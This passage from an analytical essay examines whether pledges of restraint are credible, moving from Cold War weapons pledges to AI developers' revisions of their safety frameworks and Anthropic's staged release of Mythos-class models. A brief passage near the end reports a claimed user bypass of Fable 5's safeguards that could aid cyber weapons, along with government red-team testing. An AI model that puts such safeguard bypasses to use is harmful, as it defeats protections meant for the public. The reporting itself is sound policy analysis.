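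When an actor keeps the capability ready for use, R falls towards zero and the condition shrinks to B ≤ dP. Whether the promise is believable then depends on whether someone would notice a breach and what would happen next. The condition can't be applied to the 1997 US statement, because no launch would have broken that statement. The penalty may also deter least when the stakes are highest. A president who believes missiles are on their way will not be thinking about the next election, and a company that gains a decisive lead may no longer need the customers it has offended.

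The benefit changes over time as well. Suppose B takes a new value each year, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely, and dP + R stays at 75. The actor keeps its promise in three years out of four on average. The chance of two years in a row without a breach is 56%, but the chance of at least one breach within four years is 68%. Outsiders who saw those two years might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the promise was reliable.

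The sum dP + R also affects who makes false pledges. Suppose a pledge earns an actor goodwill worth G. An actor that plans to break the pledge gains G but expects to lose dP + R, so it benefits from lying only if G is larger. With goodwill worth 50, the actor in the first row of the table would not benefit from lying. If the chance of detection fell from 0.25 to 0.1, its expected loss would drop to 30 and it would benefit. Raising the sum therefore lowers q and also makes an actor more likely to keep its pledge when tempted to break it.

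Schelling thought two countries that wanted to keep an island out of military use might have to destroy its usefulness. That would raise R, but sometimes nobody can raise R. He imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. The prisoner can't unlearn what he knows, so Schelling suggests raising P instead, by having the prisoner do something in front of the kidnapper that the kidnapper could use to blackmail him. An AI developer has a similar problem because its staff will still know how they made a model after it deletes the weights.

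Schelling also advised attaching penalties to what people can see, such as carrying weapons rather than using them. An actor following this advice would promise to give up some visible part of its capability, because outsiders may be able to check that even when they can't check how the actor uses what it has.

### Germ weapons after 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. His order, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), limited the American programme to defensive research and told the secretary of defense to recommend how to dispose of the existing weapons. The same order reaffirmed that the United States would not use lethal chemical weapons first, but the country kept its chemical stockpiles to deter other countries and to retaliate.

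The United States destroyed its biological weapons in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. It kept its scientists' knowledge and the right to study "offensive aspects" of biological agents as far as defence required. Outsiders would have had trouble telling some of that research from work on a weapon, but the country could no longer take biological weapons out of storage.

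It did not destroy everything. Nixon extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons made by living things, in February 1970. Five years later the Central Intelligence Agency found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used vault. William Colby, the agency's director, described the discovery at hearings published in the Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations' *Intelligence Activities* (1976). He had repeatedly told staff to report questionable past activities, and an officer with no direct part in the project came forward. Only two or three people in the agency were cleared for the project at any one time, and they had left few records.

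Senator Frank Church, who led the inquiry, treated the case as disobedience by employees. The government had mostly kept its promise, but for five years the president could not have known about the breach. If a government's leaders can miss a breach in their own storeroom, a foreign observer has little chance of finding it.

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. At about the same time, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), its leaders decided to do "essentially the opposite" of what Nixon had done. They set up a large new programme that used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme ran for nearly two decades in breach of the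 treaty, at five military sites and almost 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover.

Outsiders saw very little of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the treaty banning such weapons gave them no inspectors. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak at a weapons facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people. The American and Soviet governments argued about the cause throughout the 1980s, and according to the National Security Archive the controversy ended only when the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet documents published by the journalist Hoffman (2010) show that leaders debated how to hide the programme while rejecting American and British protests. The West learned its full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Detection was slow and the penalty was mostly diplomatic protest, so even a treaty obligation did little to restrain the Soviet government.

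Some Soviet officials apparently didn't believe the American promise either. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the programme. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports their conclusion that officials increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same. The Americans had sacrificed a real capability and still failed to convince their most important rival. Schelling had warned that a commitment needlessly reduces flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. The Soviet officials may also have assumed that the Americans would cheat because they were cheating themselves. A listener who is sure that every rival would lie sets q at 1, so no pledge will change his mind.

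The American case is also weaker evidence than it first appears that making a promise hard to reverse helps it hold. American officials doubted that germ weapons would be much use in battle, and the country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States therefore had little to gain from cheating, and might have kept its promise even if it had not destroyed its stocks.

### Two pledges not to use nuclear weapons first

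In June 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised that his country would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read the pledge to the United Nations General Assembly. The promise was clear, but the Soviet Union gave up no weapons to support it and could have reversed it with almost no difficulty. Western governments could count missiles and watch exercises, but they couldn't read the Soviet war plans to check whether the plans matched the pledge.

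After Germany reunified in 1990, German officials obtained Warsaw Pact records from the East German army. The records included plans to use nuclear weapons at the start of a war in Germany, even if NATO was fighting only with conventional weapons. The National Security Archive's *Russia Programs Project Postings* include a 2005 release titled "Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show".

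This evidence badly damages the pledge's credibility, but it doesn't prove that Brezhnev was lying. A plan from the 1960s cannot contradict a promise from 1982, and general staffs write plans for actions that their leaders hope to avoid, as the United States did when it planned for launch under attack. Showing that the pledge changed anything inside the Soviet forces would require an order from 1982 or later that removed the first-use options from the plans. The talk of pre-empting the West also suggests how a government could break such a pledge and feel fairly justified, since commanders who believed that NATO was about to fire could tell themselves that they were only defending the country. The two sides never fought, so the pledge was never tested. Russia dropped it in November 1993 without having to build or move any weapons.

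China has promised since its first nuclear test, in 1964, that it will not use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. For decades, most Western analysts believed that it stored its warheads separately from its missiles. If so, Chinese forces would have had to fit the warheads to the missiles before a first strike, which would have taken time and which satellites might have detected. This made China's pledge somewhat more believable than the Soviet one.

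In *Life beyond Arms Control*, Tannenwald (2020) argues that a no-first-use pledge is credible only if a country builds and operates its forces solely for retaliation. That requires restraint in targeting, alert levels, launch on warning and the purchase of new weapons. By her standard, China's forces have become less reassuring. In 2021 American researchers found hundreds of new missile silos in satellite photographs of China's deserts, and the country's move towards launch on warning requires some missiles to carry warheads in peacetime.

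People who trust the pledge answer that these changes protect China's ability to retaliate, since a country that expects to be struck first has good reason to want more missiles and faster warning. They may be right about the motive, but the same changes also make a first strike quicker and harder to detect in advance. Whatever China's leaders intend, anyone who relied on the pledge being hard to reverse now has less reason to do so.

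Secrecy makes the dispute hard to settle. As Tannenwald explains, China has traditionally argued that a country with a small arsenal and a no-first-use policy has to keep others uncertain about the size and structure of its forces. An enemy who could locate every missile might destroy them all, so secrecy makes the pledge safer for China to keep, but it also denies outsiders evidence for the pledge. China has never used a nuclear weapon, but it has never fought a war in which using one first offered a large and obvious advantage. Nobody knows whether China would keep its promise in a war over Taiwan that it was losing.

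### Motives and institutions

A promise can still be believable when the actor keeps the capability. France has been able to destroy London for decades, and hardly anyone in Britain worries about it. French leaders have no wish to do so, which makes B negative, so the condition holds even if the chance of detection and the reversal cost are both zero.

Governments have also kept large promises that nobody could verify. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each announced that they would withdraw short-range nuclear weapons from service. According to Tannenwald, they withdrew about 17,000, although the commitments were neither legally binding nor verifiable. Both governments wanted these weapons out of the field as Soviet power weakened, so neither had much reason to cheat.

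An outsider can't observe a company's motives, however, and the company could give the same account of them whether or not it was true. Better evidence would be that the company once gave up something valuable when it had no reason to expect anyone to find out. Even that is evidence only about the people in charge at the time. A company can get a new chief executive, and a rival's release can suddenly make breaking the promise much more tempting.

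Institutions make a promise more reliable by changing the terms of the condition, and they can outlast the people who set them up. An employee who can safely report a breach to a regulator raises d, and a law with heavy fines raises P. A rule that requires outside approval raises R even when the equipment is ready, because the actor must first persuade someone who may refuse.

Schelling gives the example of trucks that carried signs saying the driver did not control the alarm and the lock, so a robber would gain nothing by threatening him. In another of his examples, Yale, where he taught, protected instructors from student pressure by not letting them change a grade once it was on record. An instructor still knew how to write a higher grade, but he no longer had the authority to make it count.

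One person can hold a capability while someone else holds the permission to use it. This separation is the best reply to the view that only destroying a capability can make a promise reliable. It works only if the person who wants to use the capability can't also repeal the rule requiring permission. An outsider would therefore need to know who can change the rule and whether they would profit from changing it. The outsider would also need a way to learn of a breach without relying on the people responsible for it, and ideally evidence that the actor had once obeyed the rule even though doing so put the actor at a disadvantage.

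The Soviet biological programme failed these tests because the government that ran it also answered the protests about it. The American case is mixed. The toxin stayed in the vault despite Nixon's order, and for years nobody who knew about it reported it. But the agency's director later asked his staff for such reports, an officer gave him one, and senators then questioned the director in public.

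Actors that expect to deal with each other again have another reason to keep their word, as in the repeated game between two developers. Schelling advises such actors to start small. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, they can pay in many small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. A developer could build trust similarly, by making minor promises that outsiders can check. But outsiders could not learn much from how it handled small temptations about how it would handle a very large one, especially if a single breach could put it so far ahead that it no longer needed their trust.

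For a developer that promises not to release a finished model, B is the revenue and market position that a release would bring, and it rises sharply when a rival releases something similar. R is close to zero because the model already exists. The chance of detection is nearly 1 for a general release but might be only 0.1 for secret access that the pledge forbids. P is the loss of trust among customers, staff and regulators, plus any fines if the law makes the pledge enforceable. If B is 100, a penalty of 100 is enough to prevent the open breach, but preventing the secret one takes a penalty of 1,000. The developer may also be able to lower P openly by announcing a revised pledge before it releases the model, since the penalty then depends only on how people react to the revision.

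## How developers rewrite their safety promises

Developers write their own safety frameworks, so one that has promised not to release a model can amend the promise and then release the model without breaking its word. Suppose a developer would gain 100 by releasing a model but lose 150 in trust by openly breaking its promise. It would then keep the promise. But if customers and staff would punish a revision with a loss of only 40, the developer gains 60 by revising the promise and then releasing the model. If it describes the revision so vaguely that only half of them notice, it gains about 80.

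AI developers promised more than the United States did in 1997, so they have had more to take back. They also have legitimate reasons to revise their promises. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its models did little but chat, and by 2026 they were running code and using computers on their own. Outsiders need to know what changed to judge whether a revision updates a promise or weakens it.

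### What a changelog leaves out

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how fully developers' own accounts of their revisions describe what changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that have published one. Seven had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, counting any statement that binds a company to a practice, however weakly. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength did not count.

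For each material change, Zhu asked what someone who read only the developer's changelog, announcement or marked-up text would learn. Three examples show how the coding works:

- **Announced.** Meta's changelog records that its response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced.** Microsoft's changelog mentions "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader learns that the schedule changed, but not that Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements to its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six.
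- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Its next version has only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the difference.

Elon Musk's company xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not score them. The other eight revisions contain 392 material changes. In their accounts, the developers did not fully identify 252 of these changes (64%) and did not mention 118 (30%) at all.

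| Revision | Material changes | Not fully identified | Not identified at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
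| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Some of this depends on how the changes are counted. A changelog usually describes a revision theme by theme, so the more finely a researcher divides the text into commitments, the more changes will seem to be missing from the changelog. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead, the developers' accounts did not fully identify 49% of the changes.

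Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but the share is still 70% without them. The developers also added 173 new commitments.

Developers failed to fully identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. They entirely omitted similar shares of each, about a third of the weakenings and 30% of the strengthenings. Almost all of the gap arose because they more often described weakenings vaguely, naming the subject of the commitment without saying that it had become weaker.

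These figures depend heavily on judgement, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round and did the checks. Two further Claude models, given a sample of fifty commitments, largely agreed with Zhu on what had changed. Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was much lower, below the level that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Almost all of these disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, and they made little difference to the totals. In that sample, the share of changes not fully identified was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes and 58% under Zhu's. As Zhu revised the coding, the share of changes counted as entirely unmentioned fell from 53% in an earlier round to 30% in the final one, while the share not fully identified fell only from 67% to 64%.

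Eight revisions are also too few to compare companies or changelog styles reliably. Nobody has made the same count for other regulated documents, so we can't tell whether 64% is unusual. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, but suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply promote the new features they worked on.

A few changes never appear in a changelog because the developer replaces the file without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, mostly to fix typos or links. In one, Meta had by late March 2025 narrowed the scope of its whole framework by deleting the words that covered models that match but do not surpass the most advanced ones.

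### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an Anthropic statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy, which it described as unilateral.

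Anthropic's 2023 policy left it little room to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to rivals. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It did foresee a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but even then it would act only in consultation with governments. Otherwise, the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental.

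Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, replaced the general commitment to pause with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance as those safeguards. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog, where Anthropic wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The policy kept a narrower commitment to pause training of models that would need better security than the company had.

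Anthropic weakened its promises in two smaller ways in spring 2025, shortly before it first activated its ASL-3 protections in May. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before training models at the level below. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against employees with access to the systems that hold the model weights. Anthropic disclosed both changes and gave reasons for them, arguing in the second case that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk.

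By then a new footnote in the policy said that if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements, because its models would add little to the overall risk. But the same version also said "we will delete model weights" if Anthropic had a model that it could not secure even with temporary measures, whereas in 2023 the company had promised only to consider deletion. This was the only commitment in the policy that would have made Anthropic give up a finished model altogether, although the company expected to need it rarely, if ever.

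In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to delete weights and the remaining commitment to pause unilaterally. Zhu counted 86 material changes, with 56 commitments weakened, removed or relocated, four strengthened and 26 added. The policy's changelog describes the update in two sentences, which call it a comprehensive rewrite and link to a blog post. Anthropic has published redlines, marked-up copies showing every edit, for five revisions but not for this one, its largest.

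Zhu found that Anthropic's account did not fully identify 58 of the 86 changes and omitted 27 of them entirely. One of the 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu classed the removal of the promise on deleting weights as announced, because Anthropic explained in the post that it was replacing its unilateral commitments with more realistic ones. That classification is generous to Anthropic, since someone who read only the post would not learn that the company had ever promised to delete anything.

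Anthropic replaced the old commitments with regular Risk Reports, outside review of some of them, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments". It said it would try not to lower these goals merely because it was failing to reach them. It still pledges to delay, but only under conditions that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic had made four smaller revisions by July. It wrote that the two updates in version 3.1 did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but Zhu found five material changes in that version, four of which weakened the policy. Version 3.2 strengthened it by giving the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see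 a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth as reasons. The change also means that fewer people can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

### The argument over flexibility

In the post that accompanied version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments to act when a model crossed a threshold, but the evidence was unclear and the political climate had turned against regulation.

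Anthropic also doubted that it could, by itself, meet its requirements for more capable models. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies. The company could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

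These reasons do not all support the same change. Inconclusive tests are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a poor reason to drop the promise to pause, because a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous could wait until it can. The case for dropping that promise depends on Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would leave the least careful developers ahead. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen". Changing the promise then was more candid than waiting until a pause was due, but it means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept the original promise.

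Amodei defended the change in October 2026, in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies to promote AI safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply and summarises the dispute. Calvin's complaints included the abandoned commitments to slow down or stop, and a separate "frontier compliance framework" that he considered weaker than the main policy because it contained no binding commitments on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a company has far more influence on its rivals' safety practices if it is at the frontier, and that Anthropic's costly actions for safety in the past year far outweighed Calvin's complaints.

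Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by taking these actions, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. But even if Amodei is right about all of them, they don't address Calvin's objection. Past sacrifices are signals of what the current leaders intend, whereas Calvin objected to the loss of a commitment that would also have bound their successors.

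Other critics dispute how conditional the old promise was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the earlier policy presented some measures as unilateral commitments that Anthropic now only recommends to the whole industry. A LessWrong commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier piece on such policies, which described delaying AI development "if needed" until protections were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to read this as containing an unstated exception for cases where other developers did not delay. However, the same piece had warned that responsible developers might keep such commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead.

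Someone who relied on Anthropic's 2023 policy had good reason to expect that a pause would not depend on what OpenAI or Google did. The policy always allowed amendments, but the only loosening Anthropic described in 2023 was for an emergency on the scale of a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, which is very different from ordinary commercial competition.

### Google's lost number and missing list

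In September 2025, Google DeepMind reworded one of the danger thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework, in version 3.0. The old threshold covered a model that "Can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new one covers a model that "Has been used" to do so, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

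Zhu highlights the loss of the "2x". The figure was only an example, so the old threshold was never precise, but outsiders could cite it. If progress doubled, DeepMind would have had trouble denying that this was substantial. The other edits may matter as much. "Historical rates" could refer to any period, and the definition no longer covers a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet been used to do so. In June 2026, xAI also dropped a number, replacing its limit on how often its models could be dishonest in one test with general criteria for acceptable risk.

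Google dropped its pledge on weapons more visibly. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Two executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI development. The revised principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

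Google already had the models, data centres and engineers for military work, so removing its short list of forbidden uses let it take on such work without breaking a published promise. Journalists noticed at once because the list's absence was easy to see. The change to DeepMind's threshold is much harder to spot without comparing the old and new wording.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

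California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they make a "material modification", which the law does not define, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Each update must include a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, and the companies must send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

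California's rule lets a developer weaken a commitment as long as it explains the change. The state can also penalise a developer for breaking its published framework, so a developer that wants to do something its framework forbids has another reason to change the text first.

Zhu argues that these duties require the wrong thing, since a justification explains why a framework changed but not what changed. Microsoft, for example, said it was aligning its schedule with regulation. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't tell readers that the company halved how often it promises to review its framework. The new interval is also the longest the European code allows, so a legal minimum may have helped to weaken a stronger voluntary promise.

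SB 53 has not clearly made revisions easier to follow. Developers failed to fully identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to determine the law's effect.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. A redline would do part of this automatically. The redline that Zhu traced, for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, showed all five material changes. The company's written summaries omitted one and didn't say whether another strengthened or weakened the commitment. But a redline also shows every corrected date and comma, so readers have to work out for themselves which edits matter. If the rule required only a redline, a developer could comply and still bury an important change among hundreds of trivial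 ones.

Readers also need the old text to see what changed. Anthropic's compliance framework, which Calvin criticised, has an itemised changelog covering four versions. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the website that hosts the framework, so nobody can check the changelog against them. Anthropic uses this framework to meet SB 53's requirements, so the legal duty to justify changes may not cover its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy.

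Even a complete list of changes would give outsiders little chance to object if it were published only when the changes took effect. In 2025 Anthropic promised to publish a new version of its policy before any changes took effect. Since version 3.0 it has promised to publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it can now announce a weaker commitment and act on it the same day.

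## What developers did when restraint was costly

A developer that finds a promise burdensome can rewrite it, ignore it, or keep it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to find out what companies did after promising. It scored the sixteen companies that had accepted the White House's eight voluntary commitments of 2023.

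The commitments were often vaguely worded, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses or runs a programme to detect disloyal staff. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

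OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

The companies did best on labelling AI-made images and sound to show where they came from, with an average of 92%. Companies that make no such models passed automatically, which raised the average. The eight that make them averaged 84%. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway.

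The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores they report. This is the most worrying result for pledges of restraint, because a developer's promises don't bind someone who steals the weights.

A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. A company might guard its weights well but not describe its defences publicly, because the description could help an attacker. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores therefore measure disclosure as much as conduct, and they can't show whether the commitments changed what a company did.

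None of the eight commitments asked a company to hold back a model or turn away a customer, so one has to look at individual decisions to see how developers behave when restraint puts them at a disadvantage.

### Nine weeks without a public Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it wrote, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), also said that before releasing other models of the same class, the company would need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

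Anthropic kept the model and let a growing number of people use it.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff |
| Some weeks before April 7 | Some of the partner organisations |
| April 7 | About 50 partners, for defensive security work |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| June 9 | The public, through the guarded Claude Fable 5, and vetted partners, through Claude Mythos 5 |
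| June 12 | No customers, after a government order |
| Late June | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Mythos 5 only |
| July 1 | The same groups as on June 9 |

The pressure on Anthropic was commercial. It believed its finished product was better than anything else on the market, but did not sell it to the public for nine weeks. Nobody has published an estimate of the lost revenue. Anthropic also promised its partners up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

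The $100 million overstates Anthropic's sacrifice because it is the selling price of the free credits, not what they cost Anthropic to provide. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so the programme also gave a free trial to some of the largest customers in the world.

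Anthropic also risked little of its lead. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If Anthropic believed this, it would not have expected a nine-week delay to let many rivals catch up. The decision would be stronger evidence of restraint if a competitor had started selling a similar model in May and Anthropic had still waited.

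Anthropic literally kept its promise, since it never made Mythos Preview generally available and it released Fable 5 with the extra safeguards. But Anthropic itself judged whether those safeguards were good enough, and its statements about them are hard to reconcile. On June 2 it wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which it had not yet developed and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 seven days later. On June 12 it said that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

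So the safeguards already existed in some form on June 2, though Anthropic may not have regarded them as developed until the tests were finished. Anyone who read the June 2 post would still have expected a much longer wait. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved that fast or the standard had dropped.

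### The refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested a promise about how Claude could be used. Claude was already running on the government's classified networks, so Anthropic's terms were the main obstacle for the Pentagon.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk" on national security grounds. Just Security dates the designation to February 2026. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) describes it as a blacklist that treated Anthropic as too dangerous for the government's own use.

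Anthropic went to court over the blacklisting and was still fighting it in mid-June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a Lawfare article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026). The article calls the designation "legally dubious". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in June that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever".

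Unusually, the government punished Anthropic for keeping a promise. This raised B, the benefit of breaking a promise, in the condition for keeping one. The government could also do Anthropic more harm than any ordinary customer could. Anthropic's refusal is therefore better evidence of restraint than the nine weeks without a public release of Mythos.

The refusal did not ruin Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, three months after the designation. Its leaders could not have known this in February, so the decision was still risky when they made it. But they may have expected some benefit from refusing. Amodei believes that responsible practices attract staff and customers, and a public fight with the Pentagon is an unusually visible example of such a practice.

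The public still does not know whether anyone on a classified network had already tried the uses that Anthropic refused.

### An order from the Commerce Department

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after it released Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it cut off every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

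The government and Anthropic disagreed about why this was necessary. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the order came after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, warned that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass it had seen amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without one.

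In April Anthropic had argued that a model was too dangerous for the public, and in June the government made a similar argument against Anthropic. Amodei had written that month that the government should be able to block a dangerous deployment, though he wanted independent assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic complained that the order came without a fair process or technical facts.

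The legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein thought it at least plausible and noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department had used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and notifies one company that it needs a licence to export something. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

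Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. Under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology can count as an export to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. Regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, although it cited a provision on military intelligence in only a small group of countries.

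The department lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported bypass. The company said government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", which suggests that the launch three weeks earlier had not been reckless. Even so, Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models to test for weaknesses before release.

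The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The administration was meanwhile preparing a framework for the most capable models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that after the June order this framework was "voluntary" in name only and amounted to a licensing system. The framework was still unpublished in October. According to Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*), outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer could still share a model with other governments.

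The US government, which said in 1997 that it did not rely on launch on warning, also owned the missiles. An AI developer owns its models, but a state can overrule it. Anthropic had declared that the public could use Fable 5 and had the plans, computers and staff to provide it, but a government letter stopped the service the same evening.

In February the government wanted Anthropic to permit certain uses, and Anthropic refused. The government could punish the company but did not get its agreement. In June the government wanted a service to stop, and it stopped within hours. So far, Washington has found it easier to make a developer accept a restraint than drop one. That may change, because a government that can withhold permission for new models has considerable bargaining power.

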